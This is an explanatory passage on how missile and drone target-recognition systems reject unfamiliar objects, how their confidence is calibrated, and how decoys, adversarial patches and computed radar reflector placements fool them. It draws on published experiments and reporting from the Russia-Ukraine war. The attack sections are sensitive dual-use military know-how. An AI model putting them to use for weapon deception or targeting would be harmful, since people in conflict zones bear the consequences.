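Every score for object B is 8 lower than for object A. This divides each power of e and their sum by the same number, so both objects get the same percentages. Object B may fit none of the three classes, but a seeker with an 80% threshold would still accept it as a tank.

Adding classes helps only with objects that developers anticipate. An "other" class has the same limit, because the network learns it from examples the developers collect. To reject an unfamiliar object, a seeker needs a score for how well the object fits its best-matching class and a minimum score for accepting it. Developers usually set that minimum using known objects, so they can control how often the seeker rejects real targets but not how often it accepts unfamiliar objects.

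Object detectors can also fail on unfamiliar objects, sometimes by missing them entirely. Many score each class separately, so all the scores can be low, and their training images contain plenty of background that they learn to ignore. A detector may therefore treat an unfamiliar tractor as part of the field. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the photographs that researchers normally use to test detectors on unfamiliar objects. One common detector drew no boxes in 27% to 59% of them, depending on the training and test sets.

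Montoya and colleagues' test groups unfamiliar objects by how closely they resemble the trained ones. Detectors were most likely to give a trained label to close relatives of trained objects, such as a zebra when the list included "horse". The test also counts ignored objects as a danger, which makes sense for a car that might hit a camel, but a seeker is right to ignore a tractor. The greater danger for a seeker is mistaking a civilian vehicle, perhaps a tracked excavator, for a target it resembles.

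### When a minimum match score fails

A template matcher can decline to classify an object if its designers set a minimum match score. *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Verbout, 1993) describes a classifier that assumes every input belongs to one category from a fixed list. Both older and newer methods can therefore be designed without an "unknown" answer.

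Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested a template matcher that could label an object "unknown". It stored 72 radar views of each of ten military vehicles. They then tested it on two vehicles outside its library, the Humvee and the M35 truck, and on a T-72 tank carrying fuel drums absent from the stored version.

| Radar resolution | Humvees correctly rejected | M35 trucks correctly rejected | T-72s with drums wrongly rejected |
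|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 187 of 244 (77%) | 251 of 255 (98%) | 39 of 255 (15%) |
| 0.5 m | 61 of 244 (25%) | 242 of 255 (95%) | 24 of 255 (9%) |
| 1.0 m | 22 of 244 (9%) | 175 of 255 (69%) | 38 of 255 (15%) |

At 1.0 metre resolution, the system labelled 145 of the 244 Humvee images as M113 armoured personnel carriers because the radar no longer recorded the details that distinguish the two vehicles. Software that sharpened the images raised the number of Humvee images the system rejected from 22 to 93.

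A template matcher can reject non-targets better if it also stores templates of some of them. Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, compared the two designs on MSTAR. When they set the ordinary matcher to detect 90% of targets, it also accepted 50% of vehicles outside its library. Adding templates of lookalikes and a statistical model of the match scores reduced this to 35%. The improved matcher had no templates for these vehicles either, so storing some non-targets helped it reject others.

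A neural network can also have a minimum score, but developers first have to find a quantity inside the network that measures fit.

### Ways for a network to decline

The energy score uses the sum that softmax divides out:

energy = −ln Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Object A has an energy of −ln(64.7), or −4.17, and object B has an energy of −ln(0.0217), or 3.83. Lower energy means more confidence, so a limit of 0 would accept A and reject B. Liu and Owens (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested the energy score on a network trained on small everyday photographs. With the limit set to keep 95% of known objects, the share of unknown objects accepted was about 18 percentage points lower with the energy score than with softmax confidence. The energy score would still accept a tractor that scored 4, 2 and 1, because its energy would be the same as object A's.

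A distance score uses the network's features, the numbers its layers calculate before the final class scores. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies such a score to the radio signals of drones. The software averages the features of each known drone type, then measures each training example's distance from its type's average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The distance limit for each type is the mean of those distances plus three standard deviations.

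If one type's training examples lie a mean distance of 2 units from their average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is three standard deviations above that mean, or 3.5. The classifier accepts a new signal at a distance of 3 and rejects one at 5. If the distances follow a bell curve, this rule wrongly rejects about one in 740 genuine examples, but it does not control how many unknown drones fall inside the limit.

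OpenMax turns such a distance into an extra class. Developers fit a curve to the largest distances among the training examples of each class. For a new image, this curve gives the probability that the image lies too far out to belong to the class. The software then takes away that fraction of the class's score and gives it to "unknown". Suppose object A is far from the average tank and the curve gives 75%. Its tank score falls from 4 to 1, and "unknown" receives the other 3. Softmax on tank 1, truck 2, bus 1 and unknown 3 gives "unknown" 61%, truck 22%, and tank and bus 8% each. (The full method can adjust several of the top scores in the same way.)

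*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) uses the separate yes-or-no outputs that Vineyard and colleagues tried, one for each class, to reject unfamiliar objects. An ordinary classifier first picks the nearest class, and the system accepts that class only if its yes-or-no output exceeds 0.9. During training, each image pushes the output for its own class towards yes and the output for the most easily confused other class towards no.

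### How well rejection works

Safaei and colleagues tested these methods on thermal and visible-light images of eight vehicles, including a pickup truck and a T-72. They trained on five types at a time and treated the other three as unknown, so every test image had six possible answers, the five known types and "unknown".

| Method | Correct on thermal images at 1,000 m | Correct on thermal images at 3,000 m |
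|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| OpenMax | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| Yes-or-no outputs | 88.6% | 83.3% |

The yes-or-no outputs did best, but their lead over OpenMax shrank from 5.4 points to 1.7 at the longer range, where a vehicle covers fewer pixels. The researchers chose the unknown types at random, so sometimes the pickup was unknown and sometimes a tank was. These averages therefore do not show how often the classifier mistakes a civilian pickup for a military vehicle.

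In a more recent test on radar range profiles of aircraft under jamming, *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applies OpenMax to a network trained on nine of twelve aircraft types. The network accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft, and a known aircraft would score better than an unknown one about 90.5% of the time. That is good separation, but a threshold loose enough to accept nearly every known aircraft may still accept many unknown ones.

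Lee, Park and Kang (2026) measured this more directly in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, using ordinary photographs and driving scenes. They set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of known objects, then counted how many unknown objects it also accepted. In one example, a detector with no "giraffe" category labelled a giraffe as a horse with 96% confidence.

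| Score | Unknown objects accepted, everyday photographs | Unknown objects accepted, driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72% | 81% |
| Energy | 57% | 60% |
| Ordinary distance | 97% | 57% |
| PLUM, their own distance score | 44% | 24% |

These percentages leave out unfamiliar objects that the detector had already ignored, so they don't measure the share of all unfamiliar objects that would get through. But they show that the choice of score matters and that a plain distance can be almost useless. Part of the reason is that training doesn't require a network's later layers to keep information unless it helps separate the listed classes. When Lee and colleagues calculated PLUM's distance from one of the last layers, it accepted about 95% of the unknown objects in photographs, compared with 37% from an earlier layer (both averaged over two sets of unknown objects).

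PLUM also compares each object only with known objects of similar size. With a single limit for all sizes, the distance score rejected from 0.05% to 20% of known objects in the photographs, depending on their size and whether the edge of the image cut them off. A target looks larger as the missile approaches, so a seeker with a single limit might reject a tank at one range and accept it at another. PLUM can still mistake an unfamiliar object for a known one that closely resembles it, as when it accepted a zebra as a horse.

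No rejection method is always too strict or always too lenient. On one set of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, *HOpenCls* (2025) reports that softmax confidence rejected too few unknowns and the energy score too many. Developers therefore have to test a rejection method on the sensor that will use it. Even a listed vehicle can be misidentified if its training images lack the right view. Shaya's networks mostly labeled such vehicles as another listed type.

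### What calibration measures

Calibration is agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among predictions with 60% confidence, about 60% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 predictions:

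| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 50% | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 points | 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 |
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 10 points | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 |

This classifier is overconfident in every confidence bin, with an expected calibration error of 10.5 percentage points. A commander who allowed attacks only at around 95% confidence would expect one mistake in 20 but get about one in seven.

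A low calibration error does not make a classifier useful. If 70% of its answers are right and it always gives 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is also measured only on the kinds of object in the test. If the test included no tractors, the error does not show whether the classifier's confidence about a tractor can be trusted.

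Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Developers divide all the scores by a number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images they kept out of training. With T = 2, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the tank's share falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Object B's tank share also falls to 63%, so temperature scaling does not separate the two objects either.

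An ensemble instead averages the answers of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If five networks give "tank" 95%, 90%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the average is 55%, and the disagreement is a sign that the answer may be unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by running the image through it several times, with different random parts switched off each time. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) describes both methods as promising for radar and demonstrates dropout on ship detection.

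*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports less encouraging results for detectors that locate road users in three dimensions, where both methods calibrated poorly and also lowered accuracy. Five networks need about five times the computing of one, which is a serious drawback in a missile. Networks trained on the same images can also all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not guarantee that they are right.

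Calibration is also difficult for small, distant targets because it depends on how a correct detection is defined. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared images from drones in which a person typically fills about 0.1% of the picture. A common training method counts a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 50%. A box 4 pixels wide and 12 high that is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 vertically overlaps by only 30%, so it counts as wrong even though the detector has found the person.

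Training with this overlap rule made the network less confident about good detections. The calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least from the background. Zhang and Su replaced overlap with a measure that penalises a given pixel error equally for small and large boxes, and calibration improved relative to the overlap rule with almost no loss of accuracy. A seeker's reported calibration error therefore depends partly on how testers score slightly misplaced boxes.

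### Confidence in new conditions

Calibration often breaks down under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) warns of dangerous overconfidence on shifted data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, describes both overconfidence and underconfidence, which can vary with the type and size of the object. It also notes that temperature scaling assumes the images used to choose the scaling parameter T come from the same conditions as the images in use. A T chosen on summer footage may therefore be wrong in snow.

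A detector with a fixed confidence threshold may mostly fail by missing targets when images differ from those it was tuned on. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a detector tuned on one set of road images and tested on another, where most of its errors were misses. In a separate experiment with artificial fog, recalibration made the detector's confidence more accurate, but the detector still located objects less well. A recalibrated seeker might correctly give low confidence to a tank in fog without recognising it any better.

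Misses are safer for bystanders than false alarms, but they create pressure to lower the confidence threshold. If its missiles keep rejecting real tanks in fog, an armed force may lower the threshold from 80% to 60%, and the classifier will then accept more unfamiliar objects as targets too.

Calibration can also fail when targets become more or less common, even if every image looks just like the training images. Suppose half the objects in a test are targets, and the classifier is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence that an object is a target. That reading is nine times as likely to come from a target as from something else. If only one object in 100 is a target, the odds that an object with the same reading is a target fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

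### When targets are rare

The earlier example of a seeker among 10 tanks and 1,000 other warm objects follows a general formula for the share of acceptances that are real targets:

share = (detection rate × targets) / (detection rate × targets + false-alarm rate × other objects)

This table is for an example area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets. The first three rows use the rates that Ross and colleagues measured for vehicles outside the library, and the last two are hypothetical.

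| Seeker | Targets accepted | Other vehicles accepted | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary templates (90% detected, 50% false alarms) | 9 | 495 | 2% |
| With lookalikes modelled (90%, 35%) | 9 | 347 | 3% |
| The same, but stricter (65%, 10%) | 6.5 | 99 | 6% |
| Hypothetical (90%, 1%) | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Hypothetical (90%, 0.1%) | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Ordinary cars may be easier to reject than the vehicles in that experiment, so the false-alarm rates in the first rows may be too high for a real road. But even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, far lower than any measured, slightly more than half of the acceptances would be wrong.

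The same problem appears when a seeker searches open ground. Novak and colleagues ran their system on about 30 square kilometres of natural and man-made clutter. The first stage, which looks for bright spots, detected 95% of targets in separate images but raised 30 false alarms per square kilometre. After a second stage and the template matcher, the system detected 80% of targets and raised three false alarms in the whole area, or 0.1 per square kilometre.

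A reconnaissance drone planned at the time was expected to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day, which would mean 14,000 false alarms. If there were 500 targets in that area, the system would find 400 of them, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three false alarms, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.3 per square kilometre. Human analysts reviewed this system's output, so a false alarm wasted their time, but a false alarm in a weapon that selects its own target could kill someone.

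A missile searches far less ground. At 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, a search of 2 square kilometres would produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. If the seeker also finds a tank, it may attack the tank instead. If the tanks have left by the time the missile arrives, anything the seeker accepts as a target is a false alarm.

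## Patches, camouflage and decoys

The errors described so far were accidental, but an enemy has good reason to cause them. Armed forces have deceived heat and radar seekers for decades, and many of the same tricks should work on learned classifiers. These classifiers also face a newer threat from patterns that a computer derives from the classifier itself.

### Flares, reflectors and dummies

A simple infrared seeker looks for an area that stands out from its surroundings. Westlake describes one such rule, the contrast box filter, which compares a small window with a ring around it:

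contrast = [(window average − ring average)² + window variance] / standard deviation of ring

Suppose a ship averages 60 against a sea that averages 50, and both have a standard deviation of 5. The ship's contrast score is (100 + 25) / 5, or 25. A flare that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10 scores (2,500 + 100) / 5, or 520. A seeker that steers towards the highest score will turn away from the ship and towards the flare.

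Naval flares produce a hot cloud that is about the size of the ship and lasts 30 to 60 seconds. In a tactic called walk-off, the crew fires several flares, each farther from the ship than the last. The seeker locks on to each new cloud in turn until the ship is out of its view.

Seeker designers responded with measurements that help tell a flare from a ship, such as how elongated the shape is and how far its brightest point exceeds its average brightness. According to Westlake, infrared decoys used to work well over 90% of the time, and until the mid-1990s the ships that missiles hit had usually carried no decoys or failed to use them. He puts the decoys' current success rate at 35% to 58%. The existing seekers he describes use hand-designed measurements, so designers probably made most of this gain without deep learning. If a ship also dazzles the seeker with a beam of light or infrared,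 the chance of defeating a missile rises to 85%.

Westlake studied neural networks partly because decoys still work well against modern infrared missiles in simulations, as he notes in his poster. He wants seekers to do more than pick out bright sources. A network that has learned the shape of a ship might ignore a bright cloud with no hull or mast. This is plausible, but his tests included no decoys.

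Smoke hides a target instead of offering a false one. It blocks longwave infrared less than visible light, because its particles are small compared with the infrared wavelength. Smoke that obscures a target from a visible-light camera may therefore leave a heat seeker with a usable image, whichever recognition method the seeker uses.

Defenders can counter radar with chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that reflect the signal. They can also set out corner reflectors, which have three metal plates at right angles that send the signal back towards the radar. A small reflector can appear as bright on radar as a much larger object.

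A dummy vehicle copies the shape, heat or radar echo of a real one. A template matcher will accept a dummy that correlates well with a stored view, and a network will accept one that resembles its training images. A good dummy should therefore fool both, unless a second sensor detects something the builders failed to copy.

### Patterns computed against a classifier

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a classifier err. Software computes it by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pattern to increase errors, whereas training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. For example, if a network's tank score falls whenever one small area gets brighter, a pale mark there will lower the score, even though a person still sees a tank. A patch combines many such effects, so it need not look like anything to a person.

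In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and its weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker usually computes the pattern on a different network and hopes that it also works on the target network. Researchers can test a pattern by pasting it into existing images or by printing it and photographing it in a real scene.

Computed deception can also work against older seekers. Anyone who has a template matcher's library could calculate which changes would lower its match score most. Optimised decoys defeated the older ship detector, which also relied on hand-designed measurements, more than half the time.

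### Cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patches into aerial images of cars. They had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3. A patch on the roof lowered the detector's confidence that a car was present by 73%, and strips on the ground around the car lowered it by 86%. Random patterns lowered it by 29% on the roof and 21% on the ground.

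The random patterns matter because any large object on a roof hides part of the car. The detector's average precision, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, fell from 56% to 20% with a random roof pattern and to 6% with the computed one. Most of the drop therefore came from simply covering the roof.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed such patches and filmed three real cars for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Woo and Lee, who reprint the results, give camera heights of about 40 metres at one site and 60 metres at the other. Du and Chen's team knew the network and had computed the patches from images of the same two sites. The table shows how much of the detector's original confidence remained.

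| Patch and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, 40 m, parked in sun | 25% | 29% | Not tested |
| Roof, 40 m, parked in shade | 26% | 20% | Not tested |
| Roof, 40 m, moving | 34% | 29% | Not tested |
| Ground around car, 40 m, parked in sun | 43% | 75% | Not tested |
| Roof, 60 m, parked in sun | 51% | 75% | Not tested |
| Roof, 60 m, parked in shade | Not tested | Not tested | 21% |

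At a threshold of 50%, a detector that was 90% confident before the attack would miss the car if it kept 29% of that confidence, because its confidence would fall to 26%. If it kept 75%, it would still be 67% confident and would find the car. The patches worked well in some rows and poorly in others. The greater height may have made the patches less effective, but the two sites also had different patches and surroundings.

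The ground strips performed best in the digital tests but worst in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint change how the strips line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, report a very different result from a desert test in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. In earlier digital tests, one of their patches cut a detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size had no effect. They then fixed printed patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground while a drone filmed, mostly from about 120 metres. In 22 videos, they did not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended.

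The printed patches probably failed because of their scale. One patch would have been 48 metres wide at the resolution of the satellite images used to compute it, but the researchers printed it 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that width. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. The researchers had designed only one patch to withstand changes in size, and it failed too. Their result shows that this kind of patch is fragile, but a better-prepared attacker might do better.

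### Height, angle and light

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, varied the viewing conditions in a simulator. They limited their patches to colours a particular printer could produce and a size that would fit on a vehicle's flat upper surface. The table shows how often one patch defeated a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. The attackers knew this network, and the figures cover only vehicles the network had found without the patch.

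| Camera height, looking almost straight down | Success | Angle away from straight down | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 20–30° | 17% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 40–50° | 4% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 60–70° | 0% |

Light made less difference, with success rates of 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening. The patch's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary marking of the same size when tested against four networks that draw boxes around vehicles, as a seeker's detector might.

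Height matters because fine detail blurs together at a distance. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 30 metres in a tenth of a second, so with a similar camera the patch would start to work too late to save the vehicle. A drone diving at 30 metres per second would have a second left. A larger patch would work from farther away, but the vehicle's flat surfaces limit its size.

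A patch also has to work on images that the attacker has never seen. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 images, all 24 patches succeeded. A single patch for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of the same images. A picture of a patch hiding a vehicle from a detector can therefore be misleading if the researchers computed the patch for that picture alone.

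Shrestha and colleagues also printed the patch and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that corresponded to the simulated heights. This test is too small to rule out occasional success. A patch with a true success rate of 13.3% would still have about a 5% chance (0.867²¹) of failing in all 21 pairs. The simulated success rate for comparable views was 12.1%, so the photographs do not contradict that rate.

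These experiments all used colour images. Two inks that differ greatly in colour may be at nearly the same temperature, so the results provide little evidence about infrared seekers.

### Computed positions for radar reflectors

An attack on a radar classifier has to change the echoes. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated corner reflectors on and near the vehicles in MSTAR images, and used a computer to search for reflector positions and directions that would make a neural network misidentify the vehicles. The network was 99.6% accurate without the reflectors. The success rates below count only vehicles that it identified correctly before the reflectors were added.

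| Reflectors | What the attacker knew about the radar's viewing direction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 41% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82% |
| 1 | Direction to within 45° | 47% |
| 1 | Exact direction | 99% |

Four reflectors in random positions succeeded only 7% of the time, although they also covered every direction. The effect therefore came mostly from the positions and angles the computer chose, and much less from the added bright spots. The 99% in the last row applies only to the exact view for which the computer chose the position.

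This test counts any misidentification of the vehicle as a success. If the network mistook a T-72 for a T-62, a seeker programmed to target both types of tank would still target it. The simulation also leaves out radar shadows and signals that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically.

The reflector experiments, like the aerial ones, tested only neural networks, so they don't show whether a template matcher would be easier or harder to fool. A matcher that keeps only the brightest pixels might perform much worse if a few bright spots appeared in the wrong places. Running a template matcher on images of the same vehicles with the same reflectors would allow a direct comparison.

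### Defences and how attackers get around them

Most research on defences uses person detectors. Some defences look for a suspicious patch in the image and blank it out before the detector runs. Others limit unusually strong signals inside the network or train it on attacked images.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared defences using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the patches reduced average precision in detecting people to 31%. Nine defences raised it to between 56% and 77%. The best, NutNet, took 71 milliseconds per image. Another, PAD, reached 76% but took about 30 seconds per image, during which a missile travelling at 300 metres per second would fly about 9 kilometres.

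They also photographed 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. The patches did less harm at greater distances, and average precision rose from 60% to 85%. Brighter light also weakened them. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch directly.

These scores are for patches computed against a detector without its defence. An attacker who knows the defence can compute a patch that takes it into account. Zheng and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks get past existing defences to a substantial degree, although defences with complex or random components resisted them relatively well.

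Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a printed shirt and trousers designed to hide the wearer from a person detector. Two people wearing the clothes turned in circles in front of a camera, and an image counted as a success if the detector failed to locate the person with more than 50% confidence. The clothes succeeded in 96% of images against an undefended detector and in at least 64% against each of nine defended ones. The researchers had included defended detectors when computing the pattern, so this was a white-box attack.

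Larger patches made the attack more effective. One defence, which limits strong signals inside the network, worked against patches of the usual size but no longer helped when the researchers made the patches 1.5 times as wide and designed them to overcome it. A defence that passes a test with small patches may therefore fail against a pattern that covers a whole person or vehicle.

### When the attacker does not have the network

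An army trying to hide its tanks will seldom have the enemy's software, but some patterns also work on networks other than the one used to compute them. In Lemeire and colleagues' simulation, reflector positions computed on one network fooled another 77% of the time, more often than they fooled the original network. Positions computed on the other networks were less effective against networks they were not computed on.

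The roof patches also worked better on some networks than on others. Shrestha and colleagues computed one that beat an ordinary marking by 15 percentage points on the network it was designed to fool, but by only 3 points on a closely related one. An army could therefore put such a patch on every vehicle without knowing whether it protected them.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, had more success against drones that follow a person. They used an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracking software draw too small a box around its target. The drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away, until someone can catch it or it crashes. This worked every time on drones whose tracking network the researchers knew. It also worked on three commercial models, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, whose software the researchers had no access to.

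The umbrella attacks tracking rather than classification, and the researchers mainly considered distances of up to 20 metres. Drawing an armed drone closer would do little to protect its target. But the experiment shows that a physical pattern can affect a closed commercial product.

An enemy might also recover the weights from a missile that failed to explode. Every missile with those weights would then share a weakness until the maker retrained the network. A captured signature library would expose a template matcher in a similar way.

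### Deception in the Russia-Ukraine war

Both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war have set out wooden or inflatable copies of weapons to draw fire. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres spread over the wings and bodies of bombers at a Russian air base. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings, for example, make the aircraft hard for many computer vision models to recognise.

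Laying out tyres requires no knowledge of a network's weights. They break up the aircraft's outline, so they could lower a template matcher's score as well as a neural network's. The satellite images do not show whether any missile missed because of the tyres.

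## Drones that follow a target picked by an operator

The most common attack drone in the Russia-Ukraine war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers it into the target by radio. The enemy can prevent this by jamming, or drowning out the pilot's signal with a stronger one. Both armies have therefore added terminal guidance to some drones. The pilot marks a target while the video link works, and software on the drone steers towards it even if the link then fails.

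The last few hundred metres of a drone's flight are often the hardest. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cover 300 metres. In that time a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 150 metres, so a drone that held its course would miss it.

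Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS, and the same truck moves another 20 to 30 metres in that time.

### The Fourth Law's TFL-1

The Fourth Law, which Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in Kyiv in 2023, makes TFL-1, a guidance module that other manufacturers add to their own drones. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the screen and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the software took over. One algorithm followed the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept adjusting the truck's outline.

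NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a more recent test in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that a company employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for about the last 500 metres. The company's head of testing told NPR that its neural network uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but that humans select the target.

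It is hard to tell how many drones have the module, because the reported figure combines modules and cameras. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two companies' cameras and guidance modules are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers. Odd Systems, which is merging with its sister company The Fourth Law, makes thermal cameras. Stanislavova's *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (2026) quotes Azhnyuk as saying that Odd Systems has produced hundreds of thousands of these cameras, so they alone could account for the total. Stanislavova also reports that more than 70 Ukrainian military units use the guidance systems in combat.

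Use of these drones has probably grown a great deal since 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither Ukraine nor Russia was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025.

By August 2026, Ukrainian units could choose from 46 AI products on a state marketplace, including modules for target recognition and terminal guidance. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* reports that the defence ministry wants to equip every drone at the front with machine vision and AI. In July, TFL-1 was also officially codified, a step towards military purchasing, as part of a drone from another manufacturer, TAF Industries. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після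 втрати зв'язку* (2026) describes the same division of work between operator and drone for that model, which can finish an attack without a radio link once it has locked on to a target.

### What a tracker keeps from frame to frame

A simple tracker stores the small patch of the image that the pilot marked, along with the patch's position, size, and an estimate of its motion across the screen. In the next frame, it searches near the patch's expected position, scores each candidate for similarity, and moves its tracking box to the best match. The Institute for the Study of War similarly describes machine vision in these drones as memorising an image of the target. This method is template matching with a template that the pilot supplies during the flight and that needs no label such as "tank".

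The stored patch soon goes out of date. A vehicle looks ten times as wide at 50 metres as at 500, and the drone may see it from a new side. If the tracker never updates its patch, the match score falls and the tracker loses the vehicle. If it updates the patch every frame, small errors can add up. An error of half a pixel per frame, always in the same direction, would move the box 30 pixels in two seconds at 30 frames per second. If the vehicle is 25 pixels wide, the box would then be following the ground beside it.

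Normalised correlation tolerates a change in brightness across the whole patch, but a shadow that covers only part of a vehicle can lower the score. If the stored pattern is (1, 3, 5, 3) and a shadow lowers the last two values by 2, the new reading is (1, 3, 3, 1) and the score falls from 1 to 0.71.

Some trackers therefore run both patches through a neural network's filters and compare the outputs, called learned features, instead of the raw pixels. If the network's training images showed vehicles in sun and in shade, its outputs may change little when a shadow falls across the target. Azhnyuk presents this as one of his product's main advances. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that his software can recognise a target as it passes through shadows or a line of trees, where a tracker locked on to a set of pixels might lose it.

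A module can store a target in memory and use a neural network without selecting targets. The pilot chooses which object the drone will attack, and the software only finds that object again in each new frame. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot can click on anything on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence system, and the process resembles focus tracking in an ordinary camera. The old car in NPR's test was a target only because the pilot had marked it. Such a module therefore falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

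The distinction is less clear when the tracker loses its target. If a truck drives behind some trees and two similar trucks come out, the software may lock on to either one. The pilot cannot correct a mistake if the link has failed. Learned features might make this mistake more likely, because features that stay the same in sun and shade may also be much the same for two trucks of one type. A designer could make the drone break off the attack when two candidates score almost equally, but it would then lose some real targets.

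### Lancet's lock-on failures

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition made by Zala. In the transcript of a public CSIS event, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the analyst Samuel Bendett puts it in a class of drones with ranges of about 15 to 70 kilometres. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia first used machine vision on a drone in mid to late 2023, on the Lancet-3.

The institute reports that the lock-on mode had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. In combat footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage suggested that Lancets could hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. In February 2024, Western experts questioned how automated the drone was and whether it could recognise objects reliably.

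The drone could have struck the debris because its tracker's box had slipped from the vehicle onto nearby clutter. The video cannot rule out a different fault, and a single strike does not give a failure rate. The strike does show that a drone can hit something nobody selected even if its software only follows targets. If a civilian car had been where the debris was, the operator's correct choice of an armoured vehicle would not have protected the car's occupants.

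Lancet's maker, Zala, now says the drone can complete an attack after losing contact with its operator, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026). Zala is describing how the system should work, so its account doesn't show whether it has fixed the earlier faults. Russia has also put a lighter drone, Tyuvik, into serial production. Its developers say it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

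### Where the hit rates come from

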